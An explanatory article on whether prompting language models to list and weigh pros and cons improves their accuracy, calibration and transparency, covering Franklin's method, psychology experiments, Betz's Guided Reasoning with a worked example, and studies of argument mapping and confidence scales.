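# Prompting Language Models to Weigh Pros and Cons, and Whether It Improves Their Decisions

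## What it means to have a model weigh pros and cons

A pros-and-cons protocol is a prompt, or a series of prompts, that makes a language model list the reasons for and against an answer, assess them, and only then give a verdict. A language model is a computer program, trained on very large amounts of text, that generates writing one small piece at a time. A prompt is the text that a person or another program gives the model to respond to. The protocol can affect the verdict because each new piece of output depends on all the text before it, including what the model has already written. Reasons written before the verdict are therefore part of its input, while reasons written afterwards cannot change it.

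### One question answered three ways

For example, the owner of an eight-year-old washing machine that has stopped draining might have to decide whether to repair it for 180 dollars or buy a new one for 600.

A model can answer directly, "Repair it," without giving the owner any reasons. If the owner adds an instruction to think first, the model writes a chain of thought, which is reasoning that comes before the answer and has no required structure. For example, it might write that the repair costs less than a third of the price of a new machine and that washing machines often last longer than eight years, so the owner should repair this one. This reasoning favors repair from the start, and the instruction didn't require the model to look for reasons against it.

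A pros-and-cons protocol requires the model to follow four steps: list, rate, combine and explain. The model first lists reasons on both sides. If the decision is whether to repair a machine or replace it, a repair would save 420 dollars today and avoid scrapping a mostly sound machine. However, another part may fail within a year, and a new machine would use less electricity.

Rating these reasons involves two judgements that are easy to confuse. A plausibility rating is how likely the model judges a claim to be true, expressed in words or as a number. Argument strength is how much the reason should affect the verdict if one accepts it. The electricity claim is very plausible, but if the saving is only a few dollars a year, it should hardly affect the verdict. A second breakdown within the year is much less certain, but it would matter a great deal because the owner would have spent 180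 dollars and still need a new machine.

The model next combines the ratings into a verdict, using either a formula or its overall judgement. This procedure is called the aggregation rule. Last, the model explains the verdict by citing the reasons and ratings behind it, so that an owner who knows the machine's history can dispute any of them. *Guided Reasoning A Non-Technical Introduction* (Betz, 2024) describes a working system that leads a model through all these steps.

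### Franklin's two columns

People weighed pros and cons on paper long before anyone used software to do it. In 1772 the chemist and minister Joseph Priestley asked Benjamin Franklin whether to accept a post with Lord Shelburne. Franklin replied that he did not know enough to advise Priestley what to choose, but that he could tell him how to decide.

To make a decision, Franklin would divide a sheet of paper into two columns, Pro and Con, and over three or four days jot down the reasons that occurred to him under each heading. He then estimated their weights and struck out sets of reasons that seemed equal, such as one pro and one con, one pro and two cons, or three pros and two cons. The remaining reasons showed him which side was stronger. If he thought of nothing new and important in another day or two, he decided accordingly. He called the method "moral or prudential algebra", though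 he granted that nobody can weigh reasons as precisely as algebraic quantities.

Franklin's method includes all the steps, with cancellation as the aggregation rule and the crossed-out sheet as the explanation. He also had a theory of why it should work. He thought hard cases are hard mainly because people never have the reasons on both sides in mind at once, and forget one set by the time they think of another. The theory is sensible, but his only evidence for it was his own satisfaction with the results.

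### Scoring a judgement that comes with a probability

Testing the idea properly requires scoring confidence as well as answers. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the share of answers that are correct. When a well-calibrated person states 80% confidence, they are right about 80% of the time. But good calibration alone doesn't make answers useful. Someone who flips a coin on every two-option question and always writes "50%" will be almost perfectly calibrated.

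A good Brier score is harder to get without knowing something about the events being forecast. The score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecast of 70% scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it does not. Lower scores are better, with perfect forecasts scoring 0 and a constant forecast of 50% scoring 0.25. Researchers who test pros-and-cons prompts on forecasting questions use the same score.

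If someone assigns probability p to events that happen with frequency q, the expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The first term penalizes miscalibration, and the second is uncertainty that changing p can't remove.

### Experiments on contrary reasons

In *Reasons for Confidence*, Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) gave 73 paid volunteers at the University of Oregon a task much like Franklin's sheet. The volunteers answered general knowledge questions with two options, such as whether the Sabines were part of ancient India or ancient Rome. For one set of ten questions, each volunteer simply chose an option and wrote down a probability between 0.5 and 1 that the choice was right. For another ten, before choosing, they filled in a two-by-two table with all the reasons they could find for and against each option and rated the strength of each reason from 1 to 7.

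On the plain questions, the 68 people with usable answers were right 62.9% of the time but put their average probability of being right at 72.0%. With the table, they were right 66.9% of the time and put it at 69.7%. Their overconfidence shrank from 9.1 percentage points to 2.8, and their Brier score fell from 0.246, barely better than the coin-flipper's 0.25, to 0.209. The improvements in calibration and Brier score were statistically significant, but the four-point rise in correct answers was not.

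The table involved several tasks at once, so a second experiment, with 200 volunteers, tested parts of it separately. People chose an answer, wrote one reason supporting it, one reason contradicting it, or one of each, and then gave the probability that it was correct. Writing a supporting reason made no difference, presumably because people think of those anyway. Writing a contradicting reason significantly improved calibration, reducing the mean squared gap between stated probabilities and hit rates from 0.015 to 0.009. Writing one reason of each kind produced no significant improvement, which surprised the experimenters. They then had 44 more people write one reason for each option before choosing, and that did not help either.

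The short two-sided list, the version most like a pros-and-cons prompt, did not produce a significant improvement, but this is weak evidence that such lists don't help. Calibration error in the group that wrote both reasons fell from 0.012 to 0.006, as large a drop as in the contradicting group, but the result was too noisy to be significant. Koriat and colleagues also noticed that when people had to supply both reasons, the objection was often only a qualification of the reason they had just given in favour. People found it hard to come up with real objections, and the experimenters had to drop 11 of the 66 people in the contradicting group because they had written only or mostly supporting reasons. A prompt that requests "pros and cons" could easily produce similarly weak cons.

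In the first experiment, the stronger people rated their first reason for the chosen option, the more confident they were, with a correlation of 0.66. Their confidence was unrelated to how strongly they rated their first reason against the chosen option (−0.02) or their first reason for the rejected option (0.00). People can therefore list and rate objections without weighing them when they judge a particular question. Koriat and colleagues suggest that the exercise lowered confidence overall without making it respond to how good the objections were in each case.

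*Considering the Opposite* (Lord, Lepper and Preston, 1984) moved from trivia to the death penalty, a subject on which people have convictions. In earlier work by Lord and others, supporters and opponents of the death penalty read the same two studies, one finding that it deters crime and one finding that it does not. Both sides came away more convinced of what they already believed. The 1984 experiment repeated this with three groups, each with 20 supporters and 20 opponents. One group read the studies without special instructions. Another was told to be as objective and unbiased as possible. The last was told to ask at each step whether they would have judged the study's quality the same way if it had found the opposite.

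The group asked to be objective polarised as much as the group given no instructions, while the people who considered the opposite polarised significantly less. In a second experiment, on how people test their impressions of someone's personality, considering the opposite again worked better than an appeal to be fair. In a 2001 dissertation, Daniel Laughlin found the effect for views about technology in education, but it was not significant for views about capital punishment. Prompt writers have still taken up the contrast between a specific mental task and a general appeal. *Could you be wrong* (2025), which applies a self-questioning prompt to language models to reduce their biases, cites the 1984 paper.

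*Categorical Confidence* raises a more modest possible explanation for all this. People may simply take a request for contradicting reasons as a hint about which way to move their numbers, without getting a better sense of how much they know. *How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?* describes two similar mechanisms. People who face two opposed possibilities may just split the difference, or they may come away from the exercise unsure and move toward the middle of the scale.

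If that is all that happens, the benefit depends on whether the person was overconfident or underconfident. Suppose someone says 90% and is right 60% of the time. Moving down to 80% improves their expected Brier score from 0.33 to 0.28. For someone who says 90% and is right 95% of the time, the same move worsens the score from 0.05 to 0.07.

Language models can be overconfident or underconfident, depending on the task. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 and found that they stated 88% confidence on average and were right 79% of the time. The models tended to be overconfident on logic puzzles and on spotting fabricated answers, but underconfident on science trivia and reading comprehension, with the exception of one small model. A prompt that only moved every confidence estimate towards the middle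 would appear to work on the harder tests, where models were overconfident, but would make calibration worse on the easier ones.

### Models that already deliberate

When researchers first studied chain of thought, a person usually had to ask for it. A reasoning model is trained to produce a long chain of thought on its own before it answers. An ordinary chat model told to think step by step produces text that resembles the worked solutions in its training data. The developers of a reasoning model also have it attempt many problems with checkable answers, and they adjust it to favour the chains of thought that ended in correct answers. Habits that tend to lead to correct answers, such as rechecking a step or abandoning a bad approach, become more frequent.

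The strongest models of 2026 reason in this way without being told to, which changes what a test of a pros-and-cons protocol has to show. Such a test compares the protocol with a control prompt that contains only the question. Older models often answered the control prompt without any reasoning, so a gain from the protocol might have come from thinking of any kind. A reasoning model already deliberates under the control prompt, quite possibly considering some pros and cons. The protocol therefore has to get the model to raise objections it would have skipped, weigh them better, or set them out in a form that a person can check. It may also make no difference, or replace good reasoning with a neat table of pros and cons.

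Reasoning models may also need less correction. Michael and colleagues compared five of them, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, with six chat models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1. In most tests, both groups were told to think step by step, so the study roughly compares training a model to reason with asking it to. In one test, the models were given only a person's sex and an age the person had already reached. They had to guess the age at which the person would die and state the probability that the guess would fall within a given number of years of the truth. The researchers could calculate the true probabilities from official life tables.

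Even the best possible guesses would have scored only 56.8% on this test. The reasoning models and the chat models were similarly accurate, at 54.2% and 52.8%, but the reasoning models stated an average confidence of 53.5% and the chat models 66.5%. The typical gap between confidence and accuracy, measured within bands of similar confidence, was 0.037 for the reasoning models and 0.150 for the chat models. The models also differ in age, size and maker, so training to reason can't explain the whole difference. But if contrary reasons are meant to reduce overconfidence, at least some reasoning models of 2025 had less of it to reduce on this task.

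### Accuracy, consistency and transparency

People who recommend pros-and-cons protocols hope for three benefits. Verdicts should be more accurate, which includes better probabilities; more consistent, so that an irrelevant change of wording does not flip them; and more transparent, so that a person can see what a verdict rests on and argue with it. People often hope for all three together, but a protocol can provide any one of them without the others.

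Accurate advice isn't always transparent. "Repair it" may be the right advice, but it doesn't tell the owner why. Accuracy doesn't guarantee consistency either. Suppose a model answers the same 100 yes-or-no questions twice, in two wordings, and gets 80 right each time. If it misses a different 20 questions in each run, it has reversed its answer on 40 questions with no change in accuracy. Betz gives an invented example of such a reversal, in which a model gives one answer about the drinking habits of a man with Klinefelter syndrome and another about those of a man with an extra X chromosome, which is the same condition.

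Consistency is the easiest of the three to obtain. A model that always recommends buying a new appliance is consistent, but its advice will often be bad.

A model can be transparent and still give a bad verdict. It might rate a second breakdown as nearly certain, for no good reason, and advise against the repair because of it. But the owner can see the mistake, correct the rating, and ask for a new verdict. If the verdict then moves in the right direction, researchers call the system contestable.

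All of this assumes that the listed reasons produced the verdict, a property called faithfulness. Betz argues that an AI system can explain its answers faithfully only if it based them on explicit reasoning. Even if that is true, explicit reasoning does not guarantee faithfulness. The Oregon volunteers wrote out their objections and gave each one a number, but strong objections did not make them less sure of an answer than weak ones did, although anyone reading their tables would have assumed so.

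## A full protocol step by step, from brainstorm to verdict

Guided Reasoning, which the philosopher Gregor Betz released in August 2024, splits the work of listing and weighing pros and cons between two language models. The client model answers the user, and the guide model decides what the client has to think about and in what order. Betz built this version for Logikon, a software project for analysing AI reasoning. He defines the term more broadly, as any system in which one agent interacts with others mainly to make their reasoning follow a chosen method. Under this definition, a coach who takes a business team through an analysis of its strengths and weaknesses is also a guide.

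### From a brainstorm to an argument map

When a user asks the client for advice, the client passes the question to the guide. The guide prompts the client to propose several answers and brainstorm the pros and cons of each. The client does this in ordinary prose, which the guide then turns into an argument map, a diagram that links claims to the claims they support or count against.

To build the map, the guide first states the central issue, usually by rewording the user's question. It then takes every relevant reason from the brainstorm without marking any as a pro or a con. Next, it names the central claims, which are the rival answers, and sorts the reasons into lists for and against them. It checks these lists for repeats and omissions and revises them if necessary.

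Reasons can also bear on one another, which a simple list doesn't show. The guide therefore calls for scoring how relevant each reason is to every other reason and to every central claim. Relevance here is probabilistic, meaning that a reason supports a claim if learning the reason makes the claim more likely, and counts against it if learning the reason makes the claim less likely. The central claims aren't scored against each other, because the guide assumes that they exclude each other as strongly as possible. For n reasons and m central claims, there are n(n − 1)/2 + nm pairs to score. With 19 reasons and three central claims, that is 171 + 57 = 228 pairs.

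Most of these pairs contain claims that have little to do with each other. An algorithm finds the tree that joins all the claims by the strongest available links, then adds any other link whose score passes a threshold. For example, suppose someone is deciding whether to repair a washing machine, and one reason is that another part may fail within a year. The guide might give this reason a relevance of 0.7 to the claim that a repair saves money, 0.6 to the claim that the owner should repair the machine, and 0.1 to the claim that a new machine uses less electricity. The tree would normally include the 0.7 link. With a threshold of 0.5, the algorithm would then add the 0.6 link and leave out the 0.1 link.

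### Rating claims from the outermost reasons inward

Once the map is ready, the guide asks the client to rate the claims, starting with the outermost ones, which have no reasons attached. The client rates each of these on its own, then works inward to the central claims. For each remaining claim, the guide presents the reasons for and against it that the client has already found plausible, and the client rates the claim in light of them. If the client finds a claim implausible, the guide leaves it out of all later steps.

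Betz illustrates this with a map of seven claims. A is the central claim, and B, C and D bear on it directly. E supports C, G supports D, and F counts against D.

| Claim | Plausible reasons for it | Plausible reasons against it | Client's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| E, F and G | none | none | plausible |
| B | none | none | implausible |
| C | E | none | plausible |
| D | G | F | implausible |
| A | none | C | implausible |

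Claims B, C and D bear on A, but the client has already found B and D implausible, so it considers only C when it rates A. The client rejects A because C counts against it.

The hardest judgement in this example is how to rate D, which has one plausible reason on each side. The map doesn't show which reason is stronger, so the client has to decide. If the client had found G more convincing than F, D would have stayed in, and the client would have had to weigh C and D together. That could have changed the verdict if D supports A.

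Dropping implausible claims keeps the later steps short, but it can remove reasons that matter. Suppose the client thinks there is a 30% chance that the repaired washing machine will break down again within the year. The claim that it will break down is implausible, so the guide drops it. But a 30% chance of wasting the $180 spent on the repair is an expected loss of $54, which the owner should take into account. The guide would keep the reason if the client worded it as a risk, since it's plausible that the machine might break down. The verdict can therefore depend on how the client phrases a reason.

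After the ratings, the client drafts an answer that reflects them. The guide returns this draft with the map and a written record of the ratings, so the client can answer the user's questions about how it reached its advice.

### Should Bob buy a Mercedes?

Betz's report includes a sample run on whether Bob, who needs a reliable and cheap car, should buy a Mercedes. The client was Zephyr-7B, a small model with about 7 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. The guide ran on Llama-3-70B, which has ten times as many. Both models are old by late-2026 standards.

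Zephyr's brainstorm was sensible. It listed reliability, luxury and resale value as pros, and purchase price, maintenance and insurance as cons. It also suggested a used Mercedes, a cheaper brand such as Toyota, Honda or Subaru, or a lease. The guide turned this into 19 reasons and three central claims: that Bob should buy a Mercedes, that he should consider other brands, and that he should lease a car. Zephyr found only one reason implausible, that Bob needs a luxurious car. It rated buying a Mercedes "rather implausible" and the other two options "rather plausible".

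That is reasonable advice for someone who wants a cheap car, but the reasoning is poor. The record lists four reasons for buying a Mercedes: it is comfortable, it holds its value, a used one could be more affordable, and Mercedes cars are expensive. The last is a reason against buying one.

The brainstorm correctly listed the price as a con, explaining that it could make it hard for Bob to find a cheap option. The guide split that sentence into two claims, but it linked the high price to buying a Mercedes, as a point in favour, when it should have linked it to the difficulty of finding a cheap car. It then attached three other reasons to the difficulty claim, which were that Bob could consider a Toyota, a Honda or a Subaru. But the brainstorm had suggested these brands because they are affordable, which makes a cheap car easier to find.

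The record has other bad links. In one, Bob's need for a reliable car is listed as support for the claim that Mercedes makes reliable cars, but his need has no bearing on how well Mercedes builds them. The two claims make a good reason for buying only when taken together. Pirozelli, Rocha and colleagues (2026) call such claims linked premises in *An LLM-Based System for Argument Mining*, and their software has a separate step for joining them.

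Zephyr rated the claim that Mercedes makes reliable cars as rather plausible, but the claim never appears again in the record, not even among the reasons for buying a Mercedes, although reliability is one of the two things Bob wanted. The cost of maintenance appears twice among the reasons against, once as the need for regular maintenance and once as its effect on the cost of ownership. According to the brainstorm, resale value would matter if Bob planned to sell the car. The guide turned this into a claim that he does plan to sell it, and that claim appears in the record as support for considering a Toyota.

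The most serious problem may be that Zephyr rated the advice to consider other brands without weighing any reasons. The guide had attached all three brands to the difficulty of finding a cheap car instead of to the advice they were meant to illustrate, so the record gives the user no argument for one of the two options that scored well.

The guide does the linking, so these errors came from the larger model. Logikon warns in the notes to an early version of its software that the ability to relate reasons to each other grows with model size and is "severely limited" in models with 7 billion parameters, but the larger model in this run has 70 billion and still made mistakes.

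### How a wrong link reaches the verdict

One wrong link can do a lot of damage in Betz's seven-claim example. If the guide records C as a reason for A instead of against it, and every earlier rating stays the same, the client has one plausible reason for A and none against it, and will probably accept A. If the guide omits the link between C and A, the client has no reasons to consider when it rates A.

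Errors far from the central claim can also affect it. If the guide wrongly records E as a reason against C, the client may find C implausible. C then drops out, leaving nothing that counts against A. Later steps won't catch the mistake, because the guide only asks the client how plausible each claim is, not whether the links between claims make sense.

Bob still got sensible advice, partly because the errors didn't all favour the same side. Counting the high price as a reason against a Mercedes would strengthen the case against buying one, but restoring its reliability as a reason for buying would weaken that case. If the guide had included the point that cheaper brands make a cheap car easier to find, Zephyr might have dropped its claim that finding one is difficult, which was one of the reasons against buying. But the availability of cheaper brands is also a good reason not to buy a Mercedes.

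It's also possible that Zephyr ignored the label and correctly treated the high price as an objection. In that case the verdict was sounder than it looks from the record, but the record is wrong about how Zephyr reached it. A reader can't tell from the record which of these happened.

A right answer to a yes-or-no question is weak evidence of good reasoning, because a model can easily pick it for a bad reason. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had models choose the better of two chatbot replies and explain the choice in a critique, then compared the critiques with ones that people had written. When the models chose the right reply, their critiques were still flawed 26% of the time for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and 44% for a small model trained to judge replies. Some of the flawed critiques contained errors, while others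 criticized minor points and missed the main problem.

The researchers used a language model to compare the critiques and checked this method on only 49 examples, so the percentages are approximate. But the contrast with mathematical problems was large. The same mismatch was very rare there, since it's hard to reach the right number by invalid steps.

### Linking errors in newer models

Newer models make fewer of these mistakes but still make some. Pirozelli and colleagues built a system that uses GPT-4.1 and two versions of GPT-5 to turn written arguments into maps. They tested it on 42 short arguments from a textbook whose author had diagrammed each one. The system identified the main conclusion 92.5% of the time and got about 81% of the links right. The link test was fairly lenient because it left out arguments where the system and the textbook had fewer than two claims in common.

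The system did much worse on student essays, where almost none of its links matched those that human annotators drew. Much of this was due to strict scoring, which required the system to mark exactly the same stretches of text as the annotators, so a small mismatch at the start made everything after it count as wrong. But even when the researchers supplied the correct claims, the system scored only 23 out of 100 for finding the links between them, on a measure that penalises both missed and invented links. Pirozelli and colleagues also noticed that the maps varied considerably between runs, so a user who runs such a protocol twice may get two different maps of the same reasons.

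Models seem to mistake a con for a pro, as the guide did with the price of a Mercedes, less often than they miss or misplace a link between statements. In *Argument Structure Prediction in Online Conversations* (2026), models missed many links and tended to connect adjacent statements. When they connected the right pair, they usually labelled support and attack correctly. Pietroń, Tomski and colleagues (2026), in *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification*, found that GPT-5.2 distinguished arguments for a claim from arguments against it with 91.9% accuracy. Its accuracy was 78.0% on another collection of texts, where a sentence could also be neutral.

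The most common error on those texts was to treat a neutral sentence as an argument. For instance, one model found support for legalising marijuana in a remark that cocaine has medical uses but drug cartels control its production. A guide that searches a brainstorm for reasons can easily make the same mistake and list background information as a pro or a con.

How the guide obtains its relevance scores also matters. *LLM-based Argument Mining meets Argumentation and Description Logics* (2026) compares two ways of finding links in debates. One asks a model how two statements are related, and the other also uses the probabilities the model assigns to the possible labels. With the first method, the model relied on surface wording. About 18% of the attacks it found were by speakers on their own arguments, which is rare in a real debate, and 15% of the supports were for other speakers' arguments.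 Using the probabilities reduced these shares to 7% and 1%. Reliance on wording might explain why Betz's guide linked Bob's need for reliability to the reliability of Mercedes cars.

Some disagreements about links have no clear answer, although a high price clearly counts against a Mercedes for a buyer who wants a cheap car. In *Evaluating LLM-Driven Summarisation of Parliamentary Debates with Computational Argumentation* (2026), three people with expertise in EU politics labelled pairs of arguments as support, attack or neither. Their agreement ranged from 0.30 to 0.54, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Pietroń and colleagues rechecked 442 cases about abortion in which GPT-5.2 had disagreed with the human labels. They judged nearly half of them borderline, but still considered 80% of the 442 to be real mistakes by the model.

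One remedy is to have other models check the map. *Glassbox* (Nowak, Bickov et al., 2026) describes a chat system in which a model maps its own reasoning and several other models vote on whether the map is good enough. In the demonstration, a researcher asks whether to accept a fourth peer-review request that month. The first map left both supporting reasons unconnected to the central claim, so only the objections counted. Two of the three judging models rejected it, and the first model repaired the links. Nowak and colleagues have not yet tested whether the judging models agree with people.

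### The four assumptions behind the method

Betz's case for Guided Reasoning rests on four assumptions. The first is that AI systems ought to give correct answers and explain them. This is a value judgement, so experiments can't confirm or refute it. It's easy to accept for medical or financial advice, where someone may need to challenge the answer. For small decisions, an explanation may not be worth the extra work. In the example about Bob's car, the guide had to score 228 pairs and the client had to rate 22 claims, while a direct answer would have taken one step.

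The second assumption is that faithful explanations require explicit reasoning. But an argument map doesn't guarantee faithfulness. Nowak and colleagues acknowledge that the map shows the reasoning a model states, which may differ from the computation that produced the answer.

The third assumption is that poor reasoning makes a system less likely to answer correctly. Wang and colleagues provide some support, since the models that chose the wrong reply almost always wrote a flawed critique too. But models in the same experiment often chose correctly despite a flawed critique. The assumption therefore holds better for problems with many possible answers, such as those in mathematics, than for a choice between two options.

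The kind of poor reasoning also matters. *From Small to Large* (2026), a study of language models on medical questions, describes the typical wrong answer as one that argues confidently from a false premise. In one example, a small and a large model wrote explanations of the same form and length, but differed on a single anatomical fact that decided the answer. Guided Reasoning asks the client to rate each premise, which might expose a doubtful one. But if the client confidently states a false premise, it will probably also rate that premise as plausible, and a better map won't help.

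Finally, Betz assumes that a subject expert can't necessarily follow an advanced reasoning method, so the system needs a separate guide. There was good evidence for this among older and smaller models. In *ArgBench*, Ajjour, Quensel and colleagues (2026) tested models on 46 tasks involving arguments. DeepSeek-R1-32b, a mid-sized reasoning model from 2025, averaged only 0.35 out of 1 on tasks such as finding premises and identifying how they are related.

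Betz's later work is consistent with this. *Argunauts Training Phase III* (2025) describes training an 8-billion-parameter model to analyse arguments. At first the model failed some tasks every time. Training improved it greatly, but the improvement didn't carry over directly to conversation. When Betz gave it a passage arguing that school uniforms reduce crime and asked for a map of the argument, it replied that the passage contained no argument to map.

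The case for a separate guide is weaker with the models of late 2026. In Glassbox, the model that answers the question also draws the map, and it can do so without judges. Nowak and colleagues tested this on three sets of questions with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Claude Haiku 5.5. Accuracy was mostly close to that of ordinary chain of thought, although two kinds of map lowered DeepSeek's accuracy by about five percentage points on one set. These models could follow the method without a guide, but doing so didn't make them consistently more accurate. Adding more models doesn't necessarily help either. *DeliberationBench* (Kaushal, 2025), a controlled study of systems in which several models deliberate together, challenges the assumption that added complexity improves quality.

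### The missing accuracy test

Betz's report describes a design but gives no accuracy results. The Mercedes run is a single example, so it can't show how often the system gives good advice.

Neither Betz nor Logikon appears to have published an accuracy test since. Betz announced the release in a post from his account, ggbetz, which gave no results. He named reliability, self-explanation and contestability as the goals, offered a demonstration that ran on small models, and asked for sponsors to pay for more powerful ones. The Argunauts article measures how well a model analyses arguments, not whether Guided Reasoning leads to better verdicts, and it lists benchmarks as "coming soon". Betz's research group at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, DebateLab, had released 21 datasets by February 2026. Most contain arguments, debates or training examples, and none has a title that suggests a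 test of Guided Reasoning.

A useful test would need to compare Zephyr with its guide, Zephyr without it, and Llama-3-70B answering the same questions alone. Llama-3-70B is much larger and probably has more information about cars, so Zephyr might give better advice simply because a more capable model had organised its reasons. If Llama-3-70B alone were as accurate as the two models together, the case for the method would rest on whether its maps are good enough for people to check.

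## Rating how plausible each claim is

In Betz's protocol, the client model rates how plausible each claim is, and its verdict depends on those ratings. Many rating prompts are less specific. "Rate this reason" could mean rating whether the reason is true, whether it is relevant to the verdict, or how much it should change the verdict.

### Truth, relevance and strength

Theorists of argument draw a similar distinction. *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* (Ocampo, Nyiranziza and Ceolin, 2026) uses an established scheme that divides the logical quality of an argument into acceptability, relevance and sufficiency. Premises are acceptable if they deserve belief, relevant if they support or attack the conclusion, and sufficient if they are enough to justify it. Sufficiency is a threshold, so it differs from argument strength, which is a matter of degree.

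Suppose the owner of the broken washing machine considers three possible reasons for buying a new one. For each reason, the owner estimates the chance that it is true and rates, from 0 to 100, how much it should affect the decision if it is true.

| Reason to buy a new machine | Chance that it is true | Effect on the verdict if true | Chance × effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new machine would use less electricity | 95% | 10 | 9.5 |
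| The maker no longer sells spare parts | 10% | 95 | 9.5 |
| The old machine is white | 100% | 0 | 0 |

A model that has to give each reason a single number could give the machine's color 100, because the claim is true, or 0, because it is irrelevant. If the model multiplies its ratings for truth and strength, electricity and spare parts both get 9.5, so the owner can't tell from the scores which reason is worth checking. A phone call to the maker might raise the score for spare parts from 9.5 to 95 and settle the question, while confirming the electricity claim would only raise its score to 10.

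Strength, unlike plausibility, also depends on the decision. The electricity claim is just as likely to be true for a launderette as for a household, but it should count for much more in a launderette that runs its machines all day. Some systems, such as argumentative language models, which calculate a verdict from scored arguments, use only one number per argument, so it matters a great deal whether the model uses that number to rate plausibility or strength.

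### Words or percentages

Betz's client gave its ratings in words, such as "rather plausible", which are easy to read but can't be used directly in a formula. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that worded expressions of confidence aren't directly comparable from one answer to the next, so someone has to convert them to numbers first. This requires knowing how much confidence each word represents in the model's answers.

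In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 models to turn 11 expressions, from "impossible" to "certain", into numbers from 0 to 100. They compared the answers with averages from 20 studies of people. The models put the words in the same order as people did, but gave most of them higher numbers. The largest difference was for "possible", which averaged about 51 for the models and 37 for people. Some people take the word to mean a chance near zero and others a chance near 50%.

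The same researchers also gave each model a number, asked for a word that described it, and then asked separately what number the word meant. GPT-5.5's answers were within 4.5 points of the original number on average. Four of the smaller models missed by 26 to 28 points, which is worse than answering 50 every time. One of them was Mistral-7B, a close relative of Betz's client, Zephyr-7B. With models like these, a word-to-number table would add a lot of noise to the ratings.

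A table based on what people mean by words like "very likely" can also mislead. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, collected human ratings of 115 expressions and used them to convert the words that GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1 attached to their own answers into numbers. These numbers helped to tell right answers from wrong ones in seven of eight tests, but did worse than chance in the other, which tested GPT-4o on school mathematics. Duan and colleagues therefore developed a way to fit a separate table to each model's record of right and wrong answers.

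Percentages avoid the conversion, but they look more precise than they are. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to rate their confidence in their answers from 0 to 100. Each model gave one of its three most frequent ratings 78% to 92% of the time, and no model used more than 28 of the 101 available values. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a rating of 100 on 68% of the questions, but only 79% of those answers were correct.

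Every model's confidence tracked correctness slightly more closely on a scale from 0 to 20, and a scale from 0 to 5 worked worst. But the models were rating their own answers, and ratings of reasons may behave differently.

In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) had ten reasoning models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, rate how positive or how toxic sentences were, and compared the ratings with human ones. The sentences weren't the models' own answers. After conversion to a scale from 1 to 7, the average error per sentence was 0.44 points with fine scales (0 to 1 with decimals, or 0 to 100) and 0.55 points with coarse ones (1 to 7, or −3 to 3).

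Models that used the scale from −3 to 3 rated sentences as more toxic than people did, by 0.31 points on average, probably because they treated zero as "neutral" rather than halfway up the scale. The distortion was smaller when the prompt explained each level. A scale centred on zero may still work well for argument strength, since a reason can favour either side or have no effect, but it's a poor choice for plausibility, where the middle of the scale should mean a 50% chance.

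### A case for almost any answer

A model has to rate claims after reading the reasons for and against them, and it's easy to write a reason for nearly anything. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a person who drops a glass. The glass will probably break. But someone could argue that it will bounce, because it might land on a trampoline or a rubber mat, or that it won't break, because it might be sturdy or not fall far. Unless a claim is certain or impossible, it would be true in some circumstances and false in others, and a fluent writer can always describe the circumstances that support their side.

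Arguments like these add no evidence that the circumstances they describe are real. Suppose that 1% of dropped glasses land on something soft, that 90% of those bounce, and that 2% of the others bounce. The overall chance of a bounce is then 0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.02, or about 2.9%. Someone who raises their estimate to 30% after reading the trampoline argument has focused on the 90% and overlooked how rarely glasses land on something soft.

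If a model can produce a reason for every answer, right or wrong, the existence of a reason isn't evidence that an answer is right. A rater should change the rating only if the reason includes something the rater had overlooked. Palta and colleagues tested whether people and models follow this rule.

### The Palta experiment

They took 100 multiple-choice questions, 50 about social situations and 50 about general common sense. For each question they kept the correct answer and one randomly chosen wrong answer, which gave 200 question-answer pairs. GPT-4o then wrote a reason for each answer and a reason against it, each at most two sentences long. They told it to defend its assigned side "no matter what" and to be as creative as it needed to be.

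People and models rated each answer as 1 (impossible), 2 (technically possible), 3 (plausible), 4 (likely) or 5 (very likely). The four conditions were no reasons, the pro alone, the con alone, and both. The researchers collected 3,000 new human ratings, five for each answer in each of the three conditions with reasons. For the condition without reasons, they reused human ratings from their earlier work. They also collected 13,600 ratings from 17 models, eight of them from OpenAI. They analyzed the OpenAI models separately in case these favored reasons written by another OpenAI model.

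The ratings of correct and wrong answers moved closer together in every group when both reasons were shown. The table gives the average ratings without reasons and with both.

| Questions | Raters | Correct answers | Wrong answers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social situations | OpenAI models | 3.98 → 3.38 | 2.26 → 2.42 | 1.72 → 0.96 |
| Social situations | Other models | 3.51 → 3.19 | 2.44 → 2.66 | 1.07 → 0.53 |
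| Social situations | People | 4.11 → 3.36 | 2.34 → 2.39 | 1.77 → 0.97 |
| General common sense | OpenAI models | 4.30 → 3.76 | 2.24 → 2.49 | 2.06 → 1.27 |
| General common sense | Other models | 3.64 → 3.28 | 2.40 → 2.70 | 1.24 → 0.58 |
| General common sense | People | 4.35 → 3.70 | 2.41 → 2.24 | 1.94 → 1.46 |

On the social questions, the OpenAI models rated correct answers 0.60 points lower and wrong answers 0.16 points higher, so the gap between the two shrank by 44%. For the other models, the gap shrank by about half on both sets of questions. For people, it shrank by 45% on the social questions but only 25% on the general ones, where they rated both correct and wrong answers lower.

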